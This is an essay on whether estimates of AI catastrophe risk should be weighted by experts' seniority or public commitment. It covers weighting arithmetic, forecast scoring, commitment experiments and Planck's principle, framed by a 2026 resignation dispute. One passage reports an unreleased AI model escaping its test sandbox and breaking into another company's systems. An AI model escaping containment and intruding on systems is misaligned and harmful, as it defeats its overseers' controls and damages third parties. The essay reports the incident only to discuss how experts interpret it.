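# Should expert opinion on AI risk be weighted by career stage and public commitment?

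## What does it mean to weight an expert by career stage or public commitment?

Weighting experts means counting some people's estimates more than others' when combining them into one figure. Summaries of expert opinion on AI risk, here the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, usually give each person equal weight. An expert's career stage or public commitment might justify unequal weights. Career stage is how far along the expert is, whether by age, years since first publication, academic rank or citations, and these measures do not always agree. Public commitment means the expert has stated a position under their own name, so others can hold them to it.

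Both facts came up in a dispute in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, confirms the resignation. Coxon wrote that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was 27 and had spent three years at the two companies, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text, images and code. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than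 10%.

Less than a month later, Michael I. Jordan, a 70-year-old pioneer of machine learning and professor emeritus at Berkeley, was dismissive in an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. He called superintelligence a science-fiction term. He said many of the young people at these companies are not really engineers. He described them as naive, about 25 (he gave Coxon's age as 26), and without experience at a large firm that develops real products with discipline. He also said they know that resigning will attract attention, and that they claim to give up money although they already have their stock options.

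Some of Jordan's description fits Coxon badly. *Who is Jacob Coxon* (2026), drawing on a Wall Street Journal profile, reports that he studied mathematics at Cambridge and won two medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. Jordan was describing a group, so one exception does not refute him, but it does show the risk of judging one person's testimony by the group he seems to belong to.

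Jordan wants experts to have experience of building products, whatever their age. He makes a similar complaint about the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who is older than he is, saying that Hinton has never created a company offering real services to real people. Jordan also has arguments that do not depend on who is speaking, for instance that no step in Hinton's reasoning towards superintelligence is credible.

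The same inference is no stronger when applied to Jordan. A reader who shares Coxon's fears could say that Jordan is 70, has been on record since 2019, and is perhaps defending an old position. But in the two articles he published in 2019, he objected to the term "artificial intelligence" and said little about extinction. And someone may repeat a view for seven years because they have met no good reason to drop it.

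This case also shows that career stage and public commitment are separate facts. Coxon is junior by any measure, but few people in the field have made a more public commitment. Discounting inexperienced experts would give Coxon's opinion less weight, discounting senior experts would give Jordan's less, and discounting publicly committed experts would reduce the weight of both.

### From many opinions to one number

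Yoshua Bengio, a founder of deep learning who now warns of AI risk, gives a reason to combine expert estimates into a single number. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he argues that since nobody knows the relevant probabilities, one should average over a range of plausible values, which a poll of experts could supply. He adds that the questions require background in several fields besides AI, so the choice of whom to ask matters before anyone assigns a weight.

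Suppose the poll has three respondents. Ana puts the risk at 1%, Ben at 5% and Carla at 30%. The mean, which is the sum divided by three, is 12%. The median, the middle answer, is 5%. A weighted mean multiplies each answer by that person's weight, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the weights:

(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

With every weight at 1, this is the ordinary mean, so counting people equally is also a choice of weights. Halving Carla's weight lowers the estimate to (1 + 5 + 15) / 2.5 = 8.4%, while halving Ana's instead raises it to (0.5 + 5 + 30) / 2.5 = 14.2%. The median stays at 5% in both cases because Ben remains in the middle.

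The choice between mean and median changes the result by seven points in this example, about twice as much as halving any one person's weight. The effect of a single discount also shrinks quickly as the panel grows. In a panel of 100 with the same 12% mean, halving the weight of one person who says 30% lowers the mean by less than a tenth of a point. In a large survey, discounts matter only when they apply to a whole category of people whose answers differ from everyone else's.

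### Measuring accuracy

A weight needs some justification, and the obvious one is accuracy. There are two standard ways to assess it for people who state probabilities.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 20% to each of ten events and two of them happen, the match is perfect. If five happen, the forecasts were probably too low. Four would be weak evidence of this, because four or more would happen by luck about one time in eight even if 20% were right. Judging calibration therefore takes many questions.

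The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all the questions. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The forecaster who said 20% ten times and saw two events happen scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 on each of those two and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 on each of the other eight, an average of 0.16. A second forecaster, who gave 70% to the two events that happened and 10% to the eight that did not, averages 0.026. The second score is far better, even though the first forecaster was perfectly calibrated, because the Brier score measures how well a forecaster tells the events apart as well as calibration.

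Neither measure works on the question that divides Coxon and Jordan. No AI catastrophe of the kind in dispute has occurred, so nobody has a record of predicting one. Waiting would help little, because extinction would leave nobody to score the forecasts and a safe decade would only slightly favour the sceptics. If one expert gives extinction within ten years a 10% chance and a more sceptical expert gives it 0.1%, both expect a safe decade, with probabilities of 90% and 99.9%. After a safe decade, the sceptic would have the better Brier score, but a reader who began by trusting them equally should favour the sceptic by only about 53 to 47.

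Smaller events might stand in for the large one, but people disagree about what they mean. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The episode helped push Coxon towards resigning, according to *Who is Jacob Coxon*. Jordan told Cerf that bad engineering was the main cause. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, blamed badly designed sandboxes and said he had "zero concerns", according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

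Forecasts about what AI will be able to do are easier to score, and some have been badly wrong. Bengio writes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that before ChatGPT, most AI researchers, himself included, expected its level of ability to be decades away. That error concerned the speed of progress, and a person can be wrong about the speed but right about the danger, or the reverse.

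### Four complaints that call for different corrections

People who discount an expert often make several accusations at once. Within a few sentences, Jordan calls the young researchers naive, says they are performing, and describes them trading grand ideas among themselves as if in a Parisian café of the 1920s. A senior sceptic would instead be accused of being set in his ways. These are four separate claims: that an expert is wrong, does not believe what he or she says, is repeating what others in the same camp say, or is slow to change his or her mind.

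Reducing the expert's weight is the natural remedy for only some of them. The averages below use Ana, Ben and Carla again and start from their unweighted mean of 12%. The figures for what the evidence warrants and what each woman privately believes are invented.

| Complaint | Correction | Mean if it is true of Ana | Mean if it is true of Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to revise | Move the estimate to where the evidence points (Ana to 2%, Carla to 20%) | 12.3% | 8.7% |
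| Often wrong | Halve the weight | 14.2% | 8.4% |
| Not saying what she believes | Use the private estimate (Ana 10%, Carla 15%) | 15.0% | 7.0% |
| Repeating Ben's camp | Count her and Ben as one voice | 16.5% | 9.3% |

**Entrenchment** means revising a belief less than the evidence warrants because of an earlier stand or investment in it. A person with a steady view isn't necessarily entrenched, since the evidence may not have called for a change. Someone who revises too little out of inattention isn't entrenched either. In the table, Ana began at 0.5%. New evidence should have multiplied her odds by four, raising her estimate to about 2%, but she stopped at 1%. Carla began at 50% and should have dropped to 20%, but she stopped at 30%.

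Correcting Ana's mistake raises the mean only from 12% to 12.3%. Halving her weight instead would raise it to 14.2%, a large overcorrection, because it discards half of everything she knows to correct an error of one percentage point. In Carla's case, the two methods happen to give nearly the same result.

Showing that a particular expert is entrenched requires some idea of what the evidence warranted, which the two camps dispute. First-hand accounts can at least make it plausible that experts find it hard to give up a view they have held. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio says changing his mind "wasn't easy because I was a huge proponent". In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he looks to psychology for part of the reason leading researchers disagree so sharply. The same suspicion applies to those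 who warn about AI. Coxon, for example, came across Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which argues that a rogue AI could threaten humanity's existence, while still at school.

Having been wrong before is the strongest reason to give an expert less weight, provided there is a record to check. Even then, weights can only correct errors that differ between people. A weighted mean always lies between the lowest answer and the highest, so if every expert's answer is too low, the mean will be too low whatever the weights. The misjudgement about ChatGPT was a shared error. Shifting everybody's estimate might have corrected it, but favouring one group of researchers over another would have done little unless some group had seen the change coming.

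Critics suggest that some people who warn about AI risk don't say what they believe. Jordan calls the resignations a "moralizing performance" and the companies' appeals for regulation theatre. LeCun told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". Sceptics have long suspected AI companies of talking up the danger to make their products seem all-powerful, and Coxon denied in his posts that his warning was a "marketing stunt".

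Giving up unvested shares makes it more likely that Coxon meant what he wrote, but has no bearing on whether he is right. Questions about motive also apply to sceptics. LeCun, for example, has a new company, AMI Labs, whose prospects may depend on how much the public fears AI. If a public statement is suspect, it is better to find out what the person thinks privately, perhaps through an anonymous survey, and give that answer full weight. Such a survey could also test Coxon's claim that he only said publicly what researchers already say to one another.

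When ten people in the same camp take their view from one source, they add little to what the source said. If the errors of n experts all have the same variance, and each pair of errors has correlation r, the average of their answers is only as reliable as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent answers. Ten experts with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as about 1.8 independent ones. This correction lowers the weight of the whole group, but it doesn't imply that any one member has poor judgement.

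Coxon's circle does look close-knit. After university he joined London's rationalist community, which prizes rigorous logical reasoning, and lived in a shared house that attracted several future AI insiders. A former Olympiad teammate had quit Anthropic's safety team with a similar warning in August, and a former OpenAI colleague, Daniel Kokotajlo, urged him towards resigning. On the other side, LeCun and Jordan gave nearly the same explanation of the Hugging Face incident in interviews published three days apart. In both cases, the agreement could come from copying or from several people reasoning well about the same facts. If each of them examined the facts independently, their agreement supports the conclusion, and counting them as one voice would discard that support.

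## Does stating an opinion make it harder to revise?

Psychologists usually test this by asking some people to write down an answer and others only to think about one, then showing everyone evidence against their answer. In most of these experiments, the people who wrote their answer down revise it less. It is less clear whether having an audience strengthens this effect. That question matters more for weighting experts, because nearly every researcher has written down a view somewhere, if only in a paper or an anonymous survey, but far fewer have defended one in public.

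### Writing an answer down and signing it

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard asked 101 New York University students which of three lines matched a fourth. The right answer was easy to see. Each student also learned what three other people had supposedly answered, but the experimenters controlled those answers, and in 24 of the 36 rounds all three chose the same wrong line. The experimenters counted how many times each student went along with the wrong answer.

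Some students wrote down their answers before seeing the others'. One group used a Magic Pad, a toy slate that wipes clean when you lift its plastic cover, and erased each answer after the round. Another group wrote on unsigned paper that they later threw away. A third group signed their sheets, knowing the experimenter would collect them. Some students sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button, while others spoke aloud in front of the people contradicting them.

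| How students recorded a first answer | Average errors, anonymous | Average errors, face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.92 | 7.08 |
| On an erasable pad | 3.90 | – |
| On unsigned paper | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| On signed paper, handed in | 1.38 | 2.52 |

Writing on paper cut the errors by about three-quarters, and signing the paper did not reduce them further. The two paper groups scored the same behind the partitions, and the students who signed gave way slightly more often face to face. Deutsch and Gerard had predicted that those who signed would give way less often. They suspected that students with unsigned paper felt exposed anyway, because somebody might see what they had written. The Magic Pad results give this some support, since students who could be sure that nobody would read their answers gave way more often than those who used paper. But the pad was also wiped clean, so the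 difference might come from paper leaving a permanent record. Even the pad, which had no audience, produced more than two-fifths of the effect of paper. Each group had only 11 to 13 students, so these proportions are rough.

The students who refused to change their answers were right, and what they could see gave them no reason to revise, so they were not entrenched. Writing an answer down protected them from copying a mistake. It could protect an expert in the same way, because someone who records an estimate before hearing what colleagues think is less likely to repeat their camp's opinion.

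The experiment therefore shows that people resist other people's answers, but not how they respond to a good argument. Charles Kiesler and Joseph Sakumura ran a closer test of that in 1966. They paid people either $1 or $5 to read out a speech they already agreed with, then exposed them to the opposing case. They reasoned that a large payment gives people an outside excuse for what they said, so a small one should commit them more strongly. The people paid $1 did change their opinions less. On this account, commitment need not change an opinion when a person states it. Its effect appears only when someone later attacks the opinion, so a single survey of experts could not detect it.

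Publicity may also matter a lot to some people and hardly at all to others. *The Effect of Public Commitment on Resistance to Persuasion* (Gopinath and Nyer, 2009) reports two experiments in which the effect of public commitment depended on how susceptible people were to normative influence, the pressure to meet others' expectations, and on how close they were to the group concerned. The effect came partly from changes in how certain people were of their attitude and how important the issue seemed to them. If experts are similar, the number of public statements someone has made is a poor guide to how much those statements make them resist changing their mind. How much they rely on the approval of a particular group might be a better guide, though it is much harder to observe.

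### The wish to be consistent

Giving a first answer can also make people less accurate. In *Information Processing and Commitment*, Falk and Zimmermann (2018) found that people who wrote down an initial estimate before receiving more information ended up with less accurate beliefs. Their earlier working paper, *Preferences for Consistency* (2011), describes an experiment of this kind. Fifty-four students at the University of Bonn guessed how many peas were in a bowl. The bowl held 3,000, and students earned €10 for a close guess and less for larger errors. Twenty-eight of them wrote down a first guess, which the experimenter recorded. The other 26 looked at the bowl for about as long but wrote nothing.

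Everyone then received an unexpected hint. The students read that an earlier group had guessed 2,615 on average, and that such averages are often close to the truth. The hint was useful, since only five of the 28 first guesses were closer to the true number, 3,000. Yet the students who had already written down a guess finished an average of 512 peas further from the truth than the others, which cost them about €1.70 each. Only 28% of them finished within 300 peas of the hint, compared with 54% of the students who had written nothing. The sample is small, but chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference in accuracy.

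Falk and Zimmermann tried to rule out ways that writing a guess down could affect students besides creating a wish to be consistent. Students who have to report a guess might try harder and then trust it more, but then their guesses should have been better, and they were worse. The first guess might also have acted as an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates towards it even when it is irrelevant. Falk and Zimmermann reply that anchoring concerns random numbers from outside, while these students were responding to their own earlier statements. This reply is less convincing, because a number might influence later estimates wherever it came from. They also assume that the students who wrote nothing had formed a guess of their own. If some had only a vague impression, they had less to give up when the hint arrived.

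Another experiment in the same paper separates the wish to look consistent from these other causes. Students estimated how many times the letter *e* appeared in each of two texts, knowing that the number was the same in both. Sixty-four of them were competing for a further paid task, and a participant in another room would choose between two students based on how far apart each one's estimates were. These students' two estimates differed by 17 on average, compared with 54 among the 72 students who had no such audience. Students in both groups might have disliked contradicting themselves, so that dislike alone cannot explain the gap. Three-quarters of the participants who chose between two students picked the more consistent one.

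With that reward, consistency no longer indicated skill. Among students without an audience, those whose two estimates were closer together tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.43. This relationship vanished among students with an audience, presumably because weak estimators had also made their answers match. An expert who never wavers in public is in the same position as the students with an audience.

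Falk and Zimmermann model this as a signalling problem. Some people are strong types, who know the right answer, and the rest are weak types, who receive one unreliable clue and later another. Suppose a weak type has said "red" after the first clue, and the second clue then points to blue. If *l* is the probability that the person now gives to red, they will still say "red" when

αβ ≥ 1 − 2*l*

Here α is the share of strong types in the population, and β is how much the person values being thought strong, on a scale where being right is worth 1. If the first clue is right 60% of the time and the second 80%, *l* is 0.12/0.44, or about 27%, and the right-hand side is 0.45. When half the population are strong types, the weak type repeats an answer that is probably wrong if β is at least 0.91.

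The person in this model has correctly revised their belief but is hiding it, so a private answer would reveal what they now believe. By 2018, however, Falk and Zimmermann attributed the effect of writing down an estimate to an internal desire to act consistently. Anonymity would do little to reduce that desire, since people still know what they said before. An anonymous survey of AI researchers could therefore remove the pressure of an audience but leave much of their resistance to changing their minds.

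The signalling account also suggests that experts will find it easiest to change their minds when everyone can see that circumstances have changed, because sticking to the old answer then looks rigid. Falk and Zimmermann note that politicians who switch sides take care to explain what has changed. Bengio could point to ChatGPT, which had surprised most of his colleagues as well. An expert who is persuaded by an argument that has been around for twenty years can't point to a change like that.

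Even a casual survey answer can influence a later decision. In a third experiment in the 2011 paper, 32 students answered a survey question about how much of €15 they would hypothetically give to charity, naming €4.27 on average. When they could donate real money soon afterwards, they gave an average of €5.38, while 32 students who had never seen the question gave €7.63. About two-thirds of the first group donated exactly the sum they had named. Answering a survey may therefore create a commitment, and a panel that answers the same questions every year could give steadier answers partly because it has answered them before.

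Asking people for more detail about an opinion might make it even harder to revise. Hu and Simmons (2023) ran ten studies in which people predicted sports results or other participants' preferences. In some conditions, people also had to state how likely they thought each possible outcome was. This usually made them more overconfident, apparently because it reinforced what they already believed. Hu and Simmons had expected it to make them less overconfident.

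### Having to justify a view

Public figures also have to defend what they say. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, studied this with 325 participants and four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants expected complete anonymity, while others expected to justify their opinions to someone whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown. Half of all participants wrote down their private thoughts before stating a position and half did so afterwards, but everyone knew from the start whether they would have to justify themselves.

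Trained scorers rated each set of thoughts from 1 to 7 for integrative complexity. A person who sees only one side of an issue scores 1, and a person who sees several sides and works out how they relate scores higher.

| Person to justify the view to | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
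| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Taking a position did not by itself narrow participants' thinking, as the first row shows, but expecting to have to defend it did. When participants expected to face a stranger whose views they didn't know, those who had not yet taken a position considered more sides of the question, while those who had already taken one mostly gathered reasons why they were right. Participants who knew their audience's politics and had not yet taken a position moved their stated opinions towards the audience's.

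These differences are small and near the bottom of a seven-point scale, and complex thoughts are not necessarily accurate. A related experiment comes closer to forecasting. In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, Tetlock and Kim (1987) showed people a stranger's answers to 16 items of a personality test and asked them to predict the answers to 16 more. Some people learned before seeing the first set of answers that they would have to justify their predictions, and some learned only afterwards. Those who knew in advance formed more complex impressions, and accountability reduced overconfidence. Lerner and Tetlock (2003) reviewed the wider literature in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making* and concluded that accountability can reduce bias, increase it or have no effect, depending on the conditions.

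One of those conditions is whom people answer to. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of managers, found that having to justify a decision sometimes led them to stress whatever their own constituency would accept, even when other information was more accurate. In an advertising agency, for instance, the research department is likely to respect numbers, while the creative department is likely to respect personal judgement. A safety researcher and a sceptical professor may each have to justify themselves mainly to people who already agree with them, in which case accountability would do little to make either more self-critical.

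### Where the evidence is weaker

The best-known explanation for such findings is cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's theory that people feel discomfort when their thoughts or actions conflict and change something to relieve it. In a standard test, researchers ask students to write an essay against their own opinion. The theory predicts that students who felt free to refuse will move towards the position they argued for, whereas those who had no choice can blame the instruction and keep their old opinion.

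In 2024, 39 laboratories in 19 countries repeated this test with nearly 4,900 participants. Most of them asked students to argue for higher tuition fees, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. Students who wrote such an essay became less hostile to the increase than those who wrote a neutral one, but having a choice about writing it made no difference. Critics replied that even the students without a choice had felt fairly free, so both groups might have experienced dissonance. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) responds that students without a choice felt even freer in nine earlier studies, whose results researchers still read as support for the theory. The replication analysed about 1,270 people in each condition, compared with ten in the 1983 study it was based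 on.

The failed replication does more damage to the theory than to the experiments on commitment, because neither the line-matching task nor the bowl of peas relied on giving people a choice. It does weaken Kiesler and Sakumura's reasoning about small payments, which also assumes that people feel bound by what they do without much outside pressure. The effect that did replicate may be more relevant to experts. People who argued for a position moved towards it even when somebody else had assigned it, perhaps because they found their own arguments persuasive or because they guessed what the experimenters wanted. Researchers who write one-sided articles for years, about the danger of AI or about the foolishness of fearing it, might persuade themselves in the same way.

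The most famous story of people keeping to a public commitment is less well supported. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Festinger and two colleagues described a small group around Dorothy Martin, who had predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The book reported that when neither came, the believers became more convinced and started seeking converts. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, uses newly unsealed archives to argue that this is false. According to Kelly, the group had sought converts well before the date and gave up its belief soon after it, and Martin recanted. Kelly also found that the researchers had interfered with the group, for instance by fabricating psychic messages.

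Several later studies of failed prophecies didn't match the book either. One found that a Baha'i group's failed prediction of an apocalypse reduced its size and its members' conviction. Some scholars of religion still maintain that such groups tend to survive. Kelly answers that surviving groups are easier to find than defunct ones, and that some supposed survivors had dissolved. People who have given up jobs and reputations for a prediction can evidently abandon it when it fails on a known date.

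In the online discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a commenter observes that Festinger's team would be an example of its own theory, since the researchers saw their prediction fail and promoted it even more. That depends on what they believed. Kelly argues that they knew their central claims were false. If so, they were misleading their readers, but their own beliefs may have matched the evidence.

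Committing in advance can make people revise their beliefs more. Ebersole (2019), in *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, asked people to predict how well they would do on difficult anagrams. Some gave their prediction beforehand, and others gave it after finishing, when they could adjust it to fit how they had done. The predictions made beforehand were less accurate, and the people who made them changed their opinion of their own verbal ability more. In a final study, participants committed to an evaluation of new scientific studies before learning the results. This removed the link between their existing beliefs and their judgment of the evidence's quality, and they revised their beliefs more.

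These results are compatible with those of the bowl-of-peas experiment. Falk and Zimmermann's students had committed to an answer and could treat the hint as just another opinion. Ebersole's participants had committed either to a prediction that the anagram task would soon test, or to a judgement about a study's quality before they knew which side the study would help. The written record stopped Ebersole's participants from explaining the result away.

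### From students to experts

In these experiments, the experimenters decided who would commit, which is an advantage over any study of real experts. AI researchers who speak out were probably the most certain to begin with, or had thought about the question longest. If they then revise their opinions less than their quieter colleagues do, the experiments give reason to suspect that speaking out contributed. But they might have revised less anyway, and it is hard to tell the two explanations apart using records of repeated forecasts.

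The size of the effect is much harder to carry over to experts, because a small revision that would be entrenchment in a student would be good judgement in an expert with much more evidence. A student who has looked at a bowl for a minute has little reason to prefer their own guess to the average of 61 others, while an expert's view may rest on decades of evidence. When estimating a quantity, such as the number of peas or the number of years until some technical milestone, a person whose existing evidence is worth *n* hints should move 1/(*n* + 1) of the way towards a new hint of the same quality. If the student's glance was worth one hint, the student should move halfway. An expert whose evidence was worth 19 should move by only a twentieth.

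Other differences between the students and experts suggest the opposite. The students lost a euro or two by being stubborn, and nobody would have remembered if they had changed their answers, whereas an expert who admits a mistake may lose some standing. Unlike the students, experts also spend years exposed to critics and new results. These experiments followed people only briefly, so they can't show whether commitment weakens or hardens over a decade.

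These findings give little reason to single out public statements, however. In the line-matching experiment, students who wrote their answers on unsigned paper stuck to them as firmly as students who signed theirs. If researchers behave similarly, someone who has quietly built a career on papers that assume AI is controllable, or that it is not, may be as committed to that view as someone who posts about it to millions. Discounting opinions based on publicity would not account for the first person's commitment.

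Weighting opinions by public commitment would also treat all public statements alike. Jordan's remark that superintelligence is a science-fiction term and Coxon's charge that the companies are gambling with people's lives are positions to defend, and events next year are unlikely to contradict either outright. A published forecast about whether AI will be able to do a particular thing by a given date is closer to Ebersole's anagrams. An expert who makes one gives critics something to check, and may find it easier to change their mind if the forecast turns out wrong.

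## Do older scientists resist new ideas more than younger ones?

The experiments on commitment were too short to show what happens when someone defends a theory for thirty years. Max Planck, the physicist who founded quantum theory, believed that most scientists in that position never change their minds, and that new theories win because their opponents die. This claim is called **Planck's principle**. In *The Philosophy of Physics* (1936), he wrote that "it rarely happens that Saul becomes Paul", referring to the persecutor of Christians who became an apostle.

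Planck claimed both that scientists rarely give up a theory and that younger scientists accept its replacement more readily. Researchers have mostly tested the claim about age, by comparing the ages of people who accepted a new theory early, late or never. The claim about age is also the one that matters for weighting experts by career stage, because if stubbornness is equally common at every age, there is no reason to discount older experts in particular.

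### Four theories that won

Planck's own experience fits his principle badly. He was complaining that other physicists had ignored his reformulation of the second law of thermodynamics when he was young. Messeri (1988), in *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories*, points out that little more than ten years seem to have passed between Planck's first failed attempts at recognition and the general acceptance of his work. That is too short for a generation to die out. Nor did the two sides divide neatly by age. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading opponent, was only five years older than Planck, while Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work helped persuade physicists, was 14 years older.

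*Planck's Principle* (Hull, Tessner and Diamond, 1978) examined how British scientists responded to Darwin's *Origin of Species* (1859). Among those who had accepted evolution by 1869, age made no difference to how soon they did so. But the small minority who still rejected it after 1869 were almost ten years older, on average, than those who had accepted it. Hektoen International, a medical humanities journal, puts the sample at 78 scientists and reports that age had no influence on whether they accepted evolution, which is true of most of them but not of that minority.

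McCann found a similar pattern in the chemical revolution, when Lavoisier's theory that burning materials combine with oxygen replaced the older idea that they release a substance called phlogiston. In papers written between 1760 and 1795, older authors were less likely to use the new theory. The difference appeared only after 1785, however, when most chemists were already converting. The earliest converts, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier. McCann also argued that the rising average age of British scientists slowed acceptance among those of every age. If so, having older colleagues may also make scientists slower to accept new ideas.

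In geology, older scientists were the first to adopt the theory that the earth's crust moves. Messeri studied 96 North American earth scientists who worked on relevant problems in the 1960s and early 1970s, and used their publications to date when each stopped assuming that the crust stays in place and began working on this theory. The few who had switched by 1963 were, on average, 19 years further into their careers than those who had not. For those who switched in 1964, the gap was 23 years. The gap began to narrow in 1966, as new evidence from the sea floor and earthquakes persuaded many geologists, and then it reversed.

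Messeri explains this by the risk of supporting an unpopular idea. Young researchers who do so may damage their careers before they have properly begun, while established researchers are secure enough to take the risk. Once the idea becomes respectable, the young adopt it faster because they are less committed to the old one. This would also explain why Lavoisier's first converts were middle-aged. On this account, the same field can show opposite effects of age depending on when someone measures them.

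Messeri used publications to date when each geologist changed their mind, so some young geologists may have privately accepted that continents move while writing about safer topics. For AI researchers, which opinion is risky to publish may depend on where and when they work.

*Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics* (Diamond, 1980) gives the clearest figure for how much age matters. Cliometrics is the use of economic theory and statistics to study history. Diamond classified 117 economic historians as cliometricians or not and compared their years of birth. The relationship was statistically significant, but year of birth explained less than 10% of the variation in whether they accepted the method.

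This is a larger effect than it sounds. Suppose half of a group is old, half is young, and half of the whole group accepts a new idea. If age explains 10% of the variance, about 66% of the young and 34% of the old accept the idea. Guessing each person's opinion from age alone would be wrong about a third of the time, so age would be a poor basis for judging an individual. But a 32-point difference between the groups could still noticeably change the average of a survey. Diamond's figure was below 10%, and cliometrics also requires technical training, so some older historians may have admired the method without wanting to learn it.

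### Only the winners

All of these studies concern ideas that succeeded, so the scientists who resisted those ideas look stubborn. The studies leave out scientists who were right to resist ideas that failed.

Looking only at successful theories can be misleading. Suppose that three-quarters of new theories are wrong, that young scientists accept 60% of new theories and old scientists accept 40%, and that neither group can tell the good ones from the bad. The old would judge 55% of new theories correctly, and the young 45%. But a historian who looked only at the theories that succeeded would find that 60% of the young and 40% of the old had been right. If more than half of new theories were right, the young really would be more accurate. Studies of successful theories can't establish what share of new theories are right, so they can't show which group is more accurate.

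Choosing whom to study can introduce another bias. Diamond tried a similar test on marginal utility theory, which holds that a good's value depends on the satisfaction one more unit of it gives. He drew his sample from a list of economists who had accepted the theory. They were between 4 and 34 years old when it appeared in 1871, so the list included none of the older economists who might have resisted it. Diamond himself questioned the test's value.

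Resistance to continental drift also looks more reasonable when examined in detail. Alfred Wegener proposed in the early twentieth century that the continents move, and most geologists harshly rejected his theory. The physicist James Trefil points out that parts of it were false, such as the idea that the continents' average elevation would increase over time, and that it lacked a mechanism for moving the continents. Plate tectonics supplied one. A geologist who rejected Wegener's theory in the 1920s and accepted plate tectonics in the 1960s could have been right to do both.

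Even the last geologists to accept plate tectonics had arguments for holding out. Xavier Le Pichon, who took part in the change, recalls in *The "revolution" of Plate Tectonics* (2019) that geologists adopted the theory in large numbers before anyone had demonstrated it. A few major observations still seemed to contradict it, and its supporters set these aside until someone could explain them. The supporters turned out to be right, but geologists who waited for the explanations weren't necessarily ignoring the evidence.

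The speed of the change in geology counts against the other half of Planck's principle, that opponents don't change their minds. Trefil writes that geologists gave up the idea of a fixed earth in less than five years once the data came in. If careers last about 40 years and retirements are evenly spread, only about an eighth of a profession retires in five years, so most of the shift must have come from geologists who changed their minds.

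Applying these findings to AI risk requires care about which idea counts as new. The claim that AI could cause human extinction is newer in mainstream computer science than the assumption that it will not, but it has not been accepted as plate tectonics was. Describing Jordan's scepticism as an old man's resistance to a new truth assumes that the claim is true. Someone who thinks it false could just as easily describe him as an experienced scientist who has seen many exciting ideas fail.

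### When an eminent scientist dies

A modern defence of Planck's principle does not depend on comparing scientists' ages. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, accept that tests on scientific revolutions have given the principle little support. They suggest that revolutions may be a poor test of it, because a scientist who resists an obviously superior theory has a lot to lose. In ordinary research, where the evidence is less decisive, prominent scientists might have more influence over which ideas others pursue.

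The study covered 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. The researchers took the papers each scientist had published as senior author in the last five years of life. An algorithm then used keywords, titles and abstracts, but not citations or lists of co-authors, to find other papers on the same topic as each of these. Each set of related papers counted as a small subfield, giving 3,076 in total.

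Publication in a subfield might rise or fall for reasons unrelated to a death, so the economists matched these subfields to 31,142 others, each led by an eminent scientist who was still alive. The matched scientists had published in the same journal in the same year, were within five years of each other in age and had similar numbers of citations for the paper concerned. If publication changed after a death in the subfields that lost a scientist but not in the others, the death was the likely cause.

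After a scientist's death, the number of papers by their former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group. Papers by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by 8.6%. This rise grew over time and offset the collaborators' decline within five years. It was concentrated in highly cited work. The number of outsiders' papers in the most cited 1% of all biomedical papers rose by about 38%, while the number in the least cited quarter showed no clear change.

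Most of the newcomers came from other fields and had not been the dead scientist's rivals. They worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on other literature and were less likely to cite the scientist's own work. They usually didn't overturn what the field believed. They also weren't necessarily young, so the results do not show a new generation replacing an old one.

The data contain little evidence that the eminent scientists had been blocking ideas they refused to accept. Only three of the 452 had sat on a funding panel of the US National Institutes of Health in the five years before their deaths, and another three had been journal editors. Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a famous scientist was enough to keep outsiders away. Outsiders published about 13% more papers after the death of a scientist with an above-average citation count, compared with an uncertain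 4% more after the death of a less cited one.

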